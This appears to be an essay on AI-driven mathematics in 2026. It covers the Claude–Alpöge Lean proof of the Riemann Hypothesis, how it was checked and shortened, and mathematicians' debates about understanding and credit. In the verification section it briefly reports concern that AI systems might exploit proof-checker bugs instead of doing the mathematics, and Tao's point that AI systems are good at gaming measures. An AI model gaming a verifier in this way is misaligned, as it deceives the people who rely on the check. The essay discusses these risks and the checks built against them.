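Tymoczko's objection to the four-colour proof was about checking it. People understood the proof fairly well, because they could follow Appel and Haken's plan and see why the computer's work would complete it. The Riemann proof took a day to check, but it was hard to understand.

### The year's results

*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) uses Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were settled each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were settled a year, none with AI. In 2026, thirteen had been settled by 30 November, all with AI. The count depends on which problems Wikipedia's editors consider famous, but any reasonable list would show the jump.

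It also leaves out the problems that AI systems tried and failed to solve. The second First Proof test is more informative about failure, because mathematicians chose its ten problems beforehand and had not published them, so no system could have seen the answers in training. For seven of the problems, at least one system's answer passed. Every system failed on the other three. A mathematician with access to only one system might have done worse.

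The famous results began in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one centimetre apart. Erdős thought that even in the best arrangement, this number would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Most mathematicians had expected him to be right. In July Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra that was also widely believed.

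In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and give impossible infinite values. Whether they can was one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof, but Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two do not match. The Lean proof still counts as a proof, but someone who studies the written version may be learning a different argument, or a faulty one.

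In October, OpenAI released 377 results, most of which its models had produced from a single prompt. Pagel reported that just under half came with Lean proofs, and found most of the collection unintelligible to humans. On 18 October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of the proof was ready the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had not proved the three-dimensional case until 2025.

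On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, mathematicians also released AI-assisted work on two problems about fluids. Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked the three by how "digested" they were. He ranked a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, as the most digested. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's argument about Navier–Stokes was second. It was readable but incomplete, and was meant to show that a fluid can break down with no outside force driving it. The Riemann proof was last because it existed only in Lean.

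Four days later OpenAI announced the exact value of the matrix multiplication exponent, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. It then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December, with a Lean proof of the main result. Its model had constructed exotic spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere only if creasing is allowed.

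### What Riemann conjectured

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have long had a good formula for estimating how many there are below any given number. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 limits how far the true count can differ from that estimate. Below a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the hypothesis implies that the formula is off by at most about 1.1 million.

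Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. For large enough values of *s*, it is the sum

*ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …*

A standard method extends the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½.

By 2026 computers had confirmed this for the first 12 trillion of those other zeros. Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis, and thousands of published results assumed it. In August Anthropic had asked a research version of Claude to attack it. Claude failed, but in the process it raised the share of zeros known to lie in the right place from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a proof. That was a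 reasonable view, and in July forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a solution in the 2040s.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of Alpöge's four-page note on the work. The note's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

The proof grew out of an argument by the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To show that certain equations do not have too many solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, with each of these zeros repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

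Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with calculus, and Alpöge compared the missing tool to "differentiating whole numbers". He wrote that he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a toy problem, and that he chose the setting for trying them on the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, it proposed a chain of length √*X*, so a sum up to a million needs a chain of length 1,000.

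"Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he also said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. His is the only inside account of who contributed what, and he works for the company that sells Claude, which had gone public the day before. Readers don't need his account to judge whether the proof is correct, but they do need it to judge how much Claude could have done without an expert choosing the direction. The note suggests that his choice of direction mattered.

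### How people checked it

Volunteers who unpacked Alpöge's archive found 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, without a single comment to guide a reader. Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof, as Yates points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). This time they needed a day, partly because Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them:

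- **Is the formal statement right?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined. In words, if *ζ(s)* = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **Does it prove that statement, and not a lookalike?** Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found that they matched exactly.
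- **Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?** Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, all passed the proof.

The last question became more pressing during 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI systems had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried a system might exploit such a bug to avoid doing the mathematics. He had never seen a system try this unless someone asked it to. Still, he built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

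Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. He ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Claude helped test its own work. This is not a serious weakness, because the checkers do not use Claude's judgment and other people ran them separately.

Tymoczko could still say that people believe the theorem because they trust machines. But they have unusually good reasons to trust these machines, far better than their reasons to trust a referee who has tired partway through a long proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that something that gives humans no understanding should not be called a proof. That objection is separate from doubting that the hypothesis is true.

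In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog, Persiflage (2026) observes that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer so. Buzzard put it more bluntly: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

### Shorter versions, mostly by machine

Alpöge wrote in his note that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said the number was a joke and the draft was about 60,000 pages long (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). VnExpress' *Trò đùa của nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic gây phẫn nộ* (2026) describes mathematicians' anger at the joke. Forshaw still gave the old figure on 4 December in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026).

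Even 60,000 pages would have been hopeless to read, but much shorter versions appeared within days. McBurnett lists them, and the table adds rough reading times, assuming ten seconds per line of code, an hour per page of prose, and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Version | Who made it | Length | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | Alpöge, with Claude | About 17 million lines | 24 years |
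| Shortened Lean proof, with a reading guide | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude | About 300,000 lines | 5 months |
| Full exposition | Claude, Codex and Gemini, directed by Michael Rubinstein | 265 pages | 7 weeks |
| Readable account that lists the steps it takes on trust | Claude, directed by Jimmie Adriazola | 73 pages | 2 weeks |
| Outline of the shortened proof | Rubinstein | 45 pages | 1 week |

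At ten seconds a line, reading all 17 million lines would take about 47,000 hours, or nearly 24 working years. The short version would take about 830 hours. Cutts allowed six seconds a line and estimated more than 13 years for the original. On either estimate, one person could read the original within a career but would have little time for other work.

Bartosz Naskręcki also built an interactive map of the argument, with links to the matching lines of Lean. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to the same question about families of number fields, which are larger number systems containing the ordinary fractions. Axiom's result assumes three published theorems.

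People used the same tools to check a rival 940-page proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Claude's code was sound but almost unreadable, while readers could follow Masullo's prose and still be misled.

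### Why reading is not understanding

A reader who checked every line of the Riemann proof would know that each lemma follows from earlier ones, but perhaps not which few contain the new idea and which are routine. She might be like someone who reached a house in an unfamiliar city by following 819,000 correct directions, without learning the city's layout well enough to find another route if a road were closed.

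A mathematician who understands a proof can usually say why it takes the route it does and what would go wrong if one assumption were dropped. She can also use its ideas on another problem. For this proof, she might be able to explain why the chain of theta lifts has to be about √*X* long and what would happen with a shorter one. Nobody can learn that from a single line, because it depends on the way many lines work together.

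Axiom's extension shows that the method is reusable, but it is weaker evidence of how many people could have reused it by themselves. Applying a method to a new problem is normally good evidence that people understand it, but an AI system can now do much of that work for them.

The number of lines in a proof is also a poor measure of how hard it is to understand. A week before Alpöge's announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, described a project that had confirmed Riemann's hypothesis in Lean for zeros up to a height of 100 million. It took 240 million lines, or 66 million without comments and blank lines, and over 240,000 hours of processor time. That is far longer than Alpöge's proof, but the method is easy to explain. It calculates where the zeros are, up to a limit, and checks that they are all in the right place. It cannot prove the hypothesis,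 because there are infinitely many zeros above the limit.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

In September Claude produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes, and that the same is true of every higher power. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude took 11 days.

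That is about 100,000 lines per page. Wiles and Taylor could cite decades of earlier work, but a formal proof has to include everything that Mathlib lacks. It can therefore run to 13 million lines even when specialists have understood its main ideas for thirty years. Alpöge's proof is not much longer, at 17 million lines, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. A good part of the code may therefore be familiar mathematics written out in full. The shortened version shows that much of the rest was unnecessary.

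In October Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long and has many authors. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, translated it into Lean in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor.

Mathematicians understood why the theorems in both of these formal proofs were true, because people had the ideas first and machines then confirmed that the proofs were correct. The Riemann proof was known to be correct in November, before most of it had been explained.

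A reader of Persiflage's post objected that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, yet mathematicians accept it. This is a fair objection to the view that a single person must understand every accepted proof. But human specialists wrote each part of the classification, so a student could at least find somebody to ask about it, whereas on the day the Riemann proof appeared, a student could ask only Claude about large parts of it.

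### Could people understand it after all?

The incomprehensibility claim looked much less convincing two weeks after Alpöge released the proof than it might have at first. A machine had settled the most famous question in mathematics with an argument that its own co-discoverer could not explain, and the proof would have taken 24 years to read. But within those two weeks there was a version that took five months to read and an outline that took a week. By early December the number theorist Jack Thorne was lecturing on the proof to a packed theatre at Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

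The case resembles the chess puzzles that AlphaZero's makers set for grandmasters, where much of what seemed beyond people had just not been explained to them. It is evidence against inferring from a baffling first version of a proof that humans can never understand the result. But it does not show that every machine proof will be shortened so successfully. Claude learned its mathematics from human writing and answered a question that a human had asked, using tools that number theorists already had. A later machine might invent its own concepts and pose its own questions, and its proofs could be much harder to translate.

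Machines also did much of the explaining. Claude helped to write the original proof, the short version and at least two of the prose accounts. That is encouraging for anyone who feared that a superior mind would be unable or unwilling to talk to us. But Lean checks only the code, and no program can yet certify that 73 pages of English describe the same argument as the Lean files. With Navier–Stokes, the written and formal proofs had turned out to be different. Naskręcki's links and Adriazola's list of unproved steps help readers see where to be careful. Tao called AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

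Mathematicians now depend on machines that are able and disposed to explain, as people would depend on Good's docile machine. Much less is at stake, though, if an explanation of the primes goes wrong.

Even if the proofs are explained very well, people may not have time to learn them all. If each of OpenAI's 377 results from October took a mathematician five months to learn, one person would need 157 years to learn them all. If 377 mathematicians took one each, they would finish in five months, but by then OpenAI would have released nearly 1,900 more at October's rate.

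## 2026: What mathematicians say their work is for

People will never have time to learn most of the theorems that AI systems can prove. How much this matters depends on what they want from the theorems. Someone who only wants to know whether a statement is true can have a computer check the proof and never read it, but many mathematicians say they want something else.

### Understanding as the product

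The American geometer William Thurston gave the best-known account of that other purpose in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics". In a passage that Tao (2026) quotes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Thurston measured mathematicians' success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively" about mathematics. He denied that they have a quota of theorems to fill.

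He had learned this partly from his own career. In the 1970s he proved so much about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject, though he did not think he had exhausted it. His papers recorded what he had proved but did little to help other people learn to think as he did. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into helping others follow him.

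The philosopher Yehuda Rav made a similar point in 1999 with a thought experiment that Enayat (2026) retells in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. A mathematician types any problem into an oracle called Pythiagora, which answers "true" or "false". If proofs served only to establish truth, nobody with such an oracle would need them. Rav thought people would still want proofs, because proofs contain methods and connections that are useful elsewhere. Mathematicians do look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, which supports his view. AI systems now supply proofs as well as answers. Those proofs may contain useful methods, but somebody still has to extract them.

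Some people put more weight on truth itself. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who thinks that mathematics may have value in discovering what is true "independently of our ability to understand it". Nguyen could call the Riemann proof a complete success on the day it appeared, even though it had achieved very little by Thurston's measure at that point.

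### Concepts made for human minds

Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has written two essays on automation. According to Enayat, one from 2024 examines how machines may change the way mathematicians agree on what is valuable. The other, *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, is about concepts and includes a problem that he and DeepMind's program AlphaProof solved differently.

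The problem asks which positive whole numbers *a* and *b* make the greatest common divisor of *aⁿ + b* and *bⁿ + a* constant once *n* is large enough. The only solution is *a = b = 1*. Venkatesh began by looking at remainders after division by a prime. He does this by reflex, because primes let him divide and take logarithms much as in school algebra. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by *ab + 1*, which is usually not prime, and Venkatesh wrote that he didn't know why.

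An example shows why the choice works. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, then *ab + 1* is 7. When *n* is 5, the two numbers are 35 and 245, and 7 divides both. When *n* is 6, they are 67 and 731, and 7 divides neither. The pattern repeats every six steps, so the greatest common divisor never settles on one value. A similar argument rules out every other pair except 1 and 1.

Venkatesh concluded that primes are prominent in number theory partly because they suit human psychology. They let people reuse what they learned at school and save them from remembering a separate trick for each problem. A machine with different limits on its memory has no particular reason to organise mathematics in the same way. He thought machines might rewrite mathematical concepts so thoroughly that mathematicians of today and of the near future would barely understand each other, at least without great effort.

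Mathematicians have done this to one another before. In 1944 André Weil warned that private languages might bring the fate of the Tower of Babel on mathematics. The warning appeared in the introduction to a book in which he rewrote algebraic geometry in his own language. Mathematicians then rewrote the subject again, and Brian Conrad later said that nobody should ever again have to read Weil's book.

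This is a more plausible account of how mathematics could become incomprehensible than the usual comparison with insects, because it requires only that the machine's limits differ from ours, not that its mind be superior. But Venkatesh's example is reassuring. AlphaProof's choice was a strange way to find the answer, yet a person can follow the resulting argument at least as easily as Venkatesh's.

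He ended by arguing that communication is part of mathematics itself, borrowing Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh's definition of mathematics as "the study of mental objects with reproducible properties". For example, someone may forget what a right angle is but is unlikely to remember it slightly wrong, so one person can pass the idea to another intact. By this definition, a theory that nobody can hold in mind is not yet mathematics, however well it works inside a computer.

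### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao based his August 2026 essay on a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that July. He asked readers to assume that AI systems would soon do a reasonable share of research, and then to say what they wanted research to achieve. His own list included solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, training students, sustaining a community and creating things of lasting beauty.

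These goals used to advance together. When someone solved a hard problem with a new technique, other mathematicians took it up, students learned it, and textbooks followed. Mathematicians could therefore count solved problems and trust that the other goals were being met too. What they said they valued could differ from what they rewarded. An essay in Boston Review reports that the word "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine in ten grant proposals from the author's department, but careers have depended heavily on being the first to prove a result.

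Tao feared that AI would break the link. He cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He argued that AI systems are unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is meant to measure, and that AI companies profit from achievements they can advertise. The first reason applies poorly to formal proofs, because a program like Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it looks correct. With formal proofs, the gap that matters is between a proof being correct and people understanding it.

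He then expanded the goal of problem solving to five stages. A goal of solving as many problems as possible would reward wrong proofs, so somebody has to verify the proofs. Verified proofs may still be unreadable, so somebody has to explain them. Other mathematicians then have to digest a result, accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, they find "its right proof rather than its first proof" and put it in the textbooks, a stage Tao calls canonicalization.

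| Stage | Tao's view of machines in August | The Riemann proof by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a proof | Already much faster in many cases | Alpöge and Claude had one by November |
| Verifying it | Also much faster, with tools like Lean | Took a day |
| Explaining it | Mixed results, likely to improve | Several accounts within two weeks, mostly by machines |
| Digesting and accepting it | Useful for filtering papers, but no substitute for people | Begun |
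| Canonicalization | The stage least suited to machines | Hardly begun |

Tao also thought that a machine could explain a proof too smoothly. Human authors leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. He reproduced a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he had covered with frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. But a good tutor can also warn students about the hard parts, and there is no obvious reason a machine couldn't learn to do that.

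Tao proposed that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Under this rule, a proof that no human can explain is "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". Alpöge would have failed on 20 November, since he had not yet mastered large parts of his argument. But the people who shortened and explained the proof could start only because he had released it, so the rule makes more sense for journals than for announcements.

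In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, the mathematician Max Weinreich (2026) doubts that digestion will give people much to do. He notes that Tao disclosed that his published "digestion" of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture reported AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich compares this to an old trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure to win one game and lose the other, or draw both, but is only a messenger.

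The comparison is unfair to Tao, who understood what he was passing on. But if machines come to explain proofs better than people do, readers could go to the machines directly, and human explainers would be as unnecessary as human provers. Digestion would still be necessary, because it consists of people coming to understand a result, and nobody can do that for them.

### Whether machines will make the concepts too

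Jacob Tsimerman, a Canadian mathematician who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, expects machines to take over the creative work as well. According to Plus, he ended his prize lecture by suggesting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics in the next few years, producing conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. He told the audience that some version of today's mathematics would be lost and that "it's ok to grieve that". Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that he had just joined OpenAI's safety team.

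Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that Tsimerman most loves solving hard problems before anyone else does, and that beauty matters less to him. Being first is the part of mathematics that machines threaten most directly, so he has more to lose than a colleague who loves teaching. This may affect how he feels about his forecast, but it is not a reason to think the forecast is wrong.

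Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, called the forecast irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young researchers. He thinks the creative core of mathematics is making concepts, and that AI has not shown it can do this. In his best example, Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that equations of degree five or higher have no general formula like the quadratic formula. Évariste Galois then explained which equations have such formulas by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, but Galois's ideas changed the whole of algebra.

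Klainerman gave two reasons for doubting that machines will produce a Galois. Machines learn from finished writing, which leaves out the thinking that led to it. Engineers also train them to do well by some fixed standard, and he asked what standard could lead a machine to invent calculus.

The second reason would also rule out discoveries that humans have made. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for inventing calculus, yet Newton and Leibniz invented it. The first reason is more persuasive, although machines now also learn from their own attempts at problems, as Klainerman acknowledged in a note.

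He was writing in October, before the Riemann proof, but that proof relied largely on existing tools, so it does not refute him. According to McBurnett, Alpöge himself thinks the proof shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts.

*Obstructions to the ampleness of invariant jet differentials on complete intersections* (2026) gives another example in Klainerman's favour. A machine found a correct counterexample in geometry, but the mathematician who studied it needed some weeks of thought to understand why it worked, using an idea that was "nowhere in the output of the machine". This is a single case, and it does not show that a machine could not have found the idea if asked.

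Klainerman's claim that AI has not made important concepts would become false as soon as AI made one, though people might be slow to notice. Galois's main work did not appear in print until 1846, 14 years after his death. OpenAI's October release could contain a definition that will matter in thirty years.

He also holds a safer belief, that people will still have to decide which questions matter. Venkatesh quotes the American mathematician Edward Huntington, who observed in 1937 that axioms may force an answer but never force anyone to ask the question. Huntington wrote that questions come from "the realm of human volition". *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) likewise urges mathematicians to stop asking what will happen to their subject and decide what they want to happen.

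However capable a machine became, it would not take that decision away from mathematicians, because the decision concerns what people want to know. But they could still give it up. If a machine's suggestions were always more interesting than their own, most mathematicians might get into the habit of following them.

### Whether a proof needs a reader

De Toffoli and Duede refused to call the Riemann code a proof because of what proofs have done for their readers. A proof gives a reader grounds for belief that do not depend on anyone's word, because in principle she can check all of it herself. They think a proof can do this only if people can understand and share it.

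Someone who runs Lean on Alpöge's files is not relying on his word either. De Toffoli and Duede also concede that mathematicians routinely trust results from outside their own fields. Their argument therefore explains what people want from proofs better than it explains when to believe a theorem.

It also would not keep human mathematicians employed. A machine would meet the standard if it wrote proofs that any good student could follow and explain to a friend. The standard protects readers, so it would be just as reasonable if machines wrote the proofs.

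### Credit for understanding

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026), a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, describes a flaw, unrelated to AI, in how mathematicians award credit. He recalls adding what he considers his best theorem to the last slide of a conference talk. He never wrote out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would, but by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone else to do so.

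Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, call this system the "ownership culture" and expect AI to end it. McBurnett quotes their comparison with a city that uses gold as money until strangers bring a philosopher's stone, which makes gold useless as money because anyone can now make it. Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to earn credit for deep understanding, judgment, vision and clear communication instead. In their blog summary, they propose that universities hire people based on talks and long conversations, and that a doctoral thesis need not contain the first proof of anything. Etingof has worked part-time as a consultant for Anthropic since July, though he says he held these views before then.

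The new system would have its own problems. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that judgment and taste are harder to see than a count of theorems, and so easier to fake. A committee that hires on conversation may also favour candidates who speak fluently or remind its members of themselves. The old system had not disappeared by the autumn, either. Klainerman reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on fluids, felt pressure to release their results before they had time to make the machine-written proofs readable.

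Etingof and Gerovitch admit that AI may eventually become better than people even at choosing questions. But they argue that humans will always have something to contribute, because any library of results is finite and mathematics is infinite. That is true, but it does not show that anyone would need human contributions if AI could do the same work far better.

Their comparison with fire departments is better. A society keeps firefighters trained between fires, and it might likewise pay mathematicians to stay in practice in case it needs people who can judge what the machines are doing. This reason would hold even if machines explained everything well, since a society that cannot judge an explanation has to accept it on trust. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* similarly defends people's part in forming and criticising mathematical judgments, without assuming that only humans can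 make them.

### Who controls the machines

Mathematicians had begun to organise before the year's most famous results. In September 2025, Johan Commelin, Mateja Jamnik, Venkatesh and two colleagues held a workshop on mechanization in Leiden. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) sums up one worry as "means reshape ends": what machines can do may come to determine what mathematicians consider important. Klainerman's view of the Navier–Stokes result is an example. He thinks it teaches little about real fluids, and that before computers it would have been "professional malpractice" to encourage anyone to construct such a solution by hand.

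The workshop led to the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published on 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It makes 23 recommendations to mathematicians, organisations, funders and policymakers. It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, make papers easier to review and track down the sources of the ideas that machines reuse. It also holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that thousands have signed it. De Toffoli and Duede say many people think AI companies have ignored parts of it.

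The rule about responsibility concerns whom people can hold to account, so better machines would not undermine it. They would make it harder to follow, though, because a person who cannot explain a proof can take responsibility for releasing it but can hardly answer questions about it.

The Association for Human Mathematics goes further. It grew out of Weinreich's call for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics, which drew about 150 emails. More than 100 mathematicians launched it on 9 September, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and by late September it had about 700 members. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), issued on the day of the Riemann announcement, made several objections.

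The association said that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the proof was correct, but independent checkers passed it within a day. Its complaint that nobody understood the proof was fair on 20 November but became weaker with each new explanation.

Its main objection was to the power of the few unelected companies that own the machines. The association wants democratic oversight and research that does not depend on the companies' products. Gualtieri (2026), in *Mathematics and the LLM*, similarly accuses the leading American laboratories of trying to privatise scientific inquiry. This objection would still apply if the machines explained well and made good definitions, and it would probably be stronger, because mathematicians would rely on the companies for even more.

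The Riemann result was checked openly, so people did not have to trust Anthropic about it, which answers part of the complaint. But they did depend on companies to find the proof and, mostly, to explain it. Klainerman wants universities and public funders to form a consortium that would give researchers powerful AI with guaranteed confidentiality. That would reduce the dependence without giving up AI, as the association would prefer.

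### Doing mathematics for its own sake

Weinreich also thinks mathematicians care more about solving problems than about having solutions. As evidence, he notes that they invite one another to speak about whatever they last proved, however unimportant. He compares them to athletes, whose job is less to win than to play well. According to Boston Review, the Belgian mathematician Pierre Deligne said when he received the Abel Prize that he had chosen research when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing".

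Nothing a machine can do would refute this view, just as chess programs did not make chess pointless. But Deligne's remark was also about earning a living. Although people can still do mathematics for play, machines take away one of the reasons universities had for paying them. Weinreich himself finds it hard to see why anyone would pay a person to prompt a computer. Harvey Lederman offers the consolation that discovery still brings joy and understanding, but that does not provide mathematicians with an income.

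The evidence about morale in these accounts is anecdotal. Avigad wrote on a slide in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026) that "everyone is anxious" and that students and early-career researchers especially do not know what to do, though he expects mathematics to thrive. *Math after AI* (2026) describes excitement and grief, and Monash Lens quotes a mathematician who had a "profound spiritual crisis". Hugo Duminil-Copin said that OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field. Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he could not promise them a research career.

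A statement by Fields medallists about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians had 8,000 signatures by late September, but the signatures don't show how common that view is, because people who were content had no reason to sign. In December the computer scientist Scott Aaronson publicised a survey of researchers in theoretical computer science about how one of their main conferences should change. The number of applicants for mathematics doctorates over the next few years will be better evidence of how many people have become discouraged.
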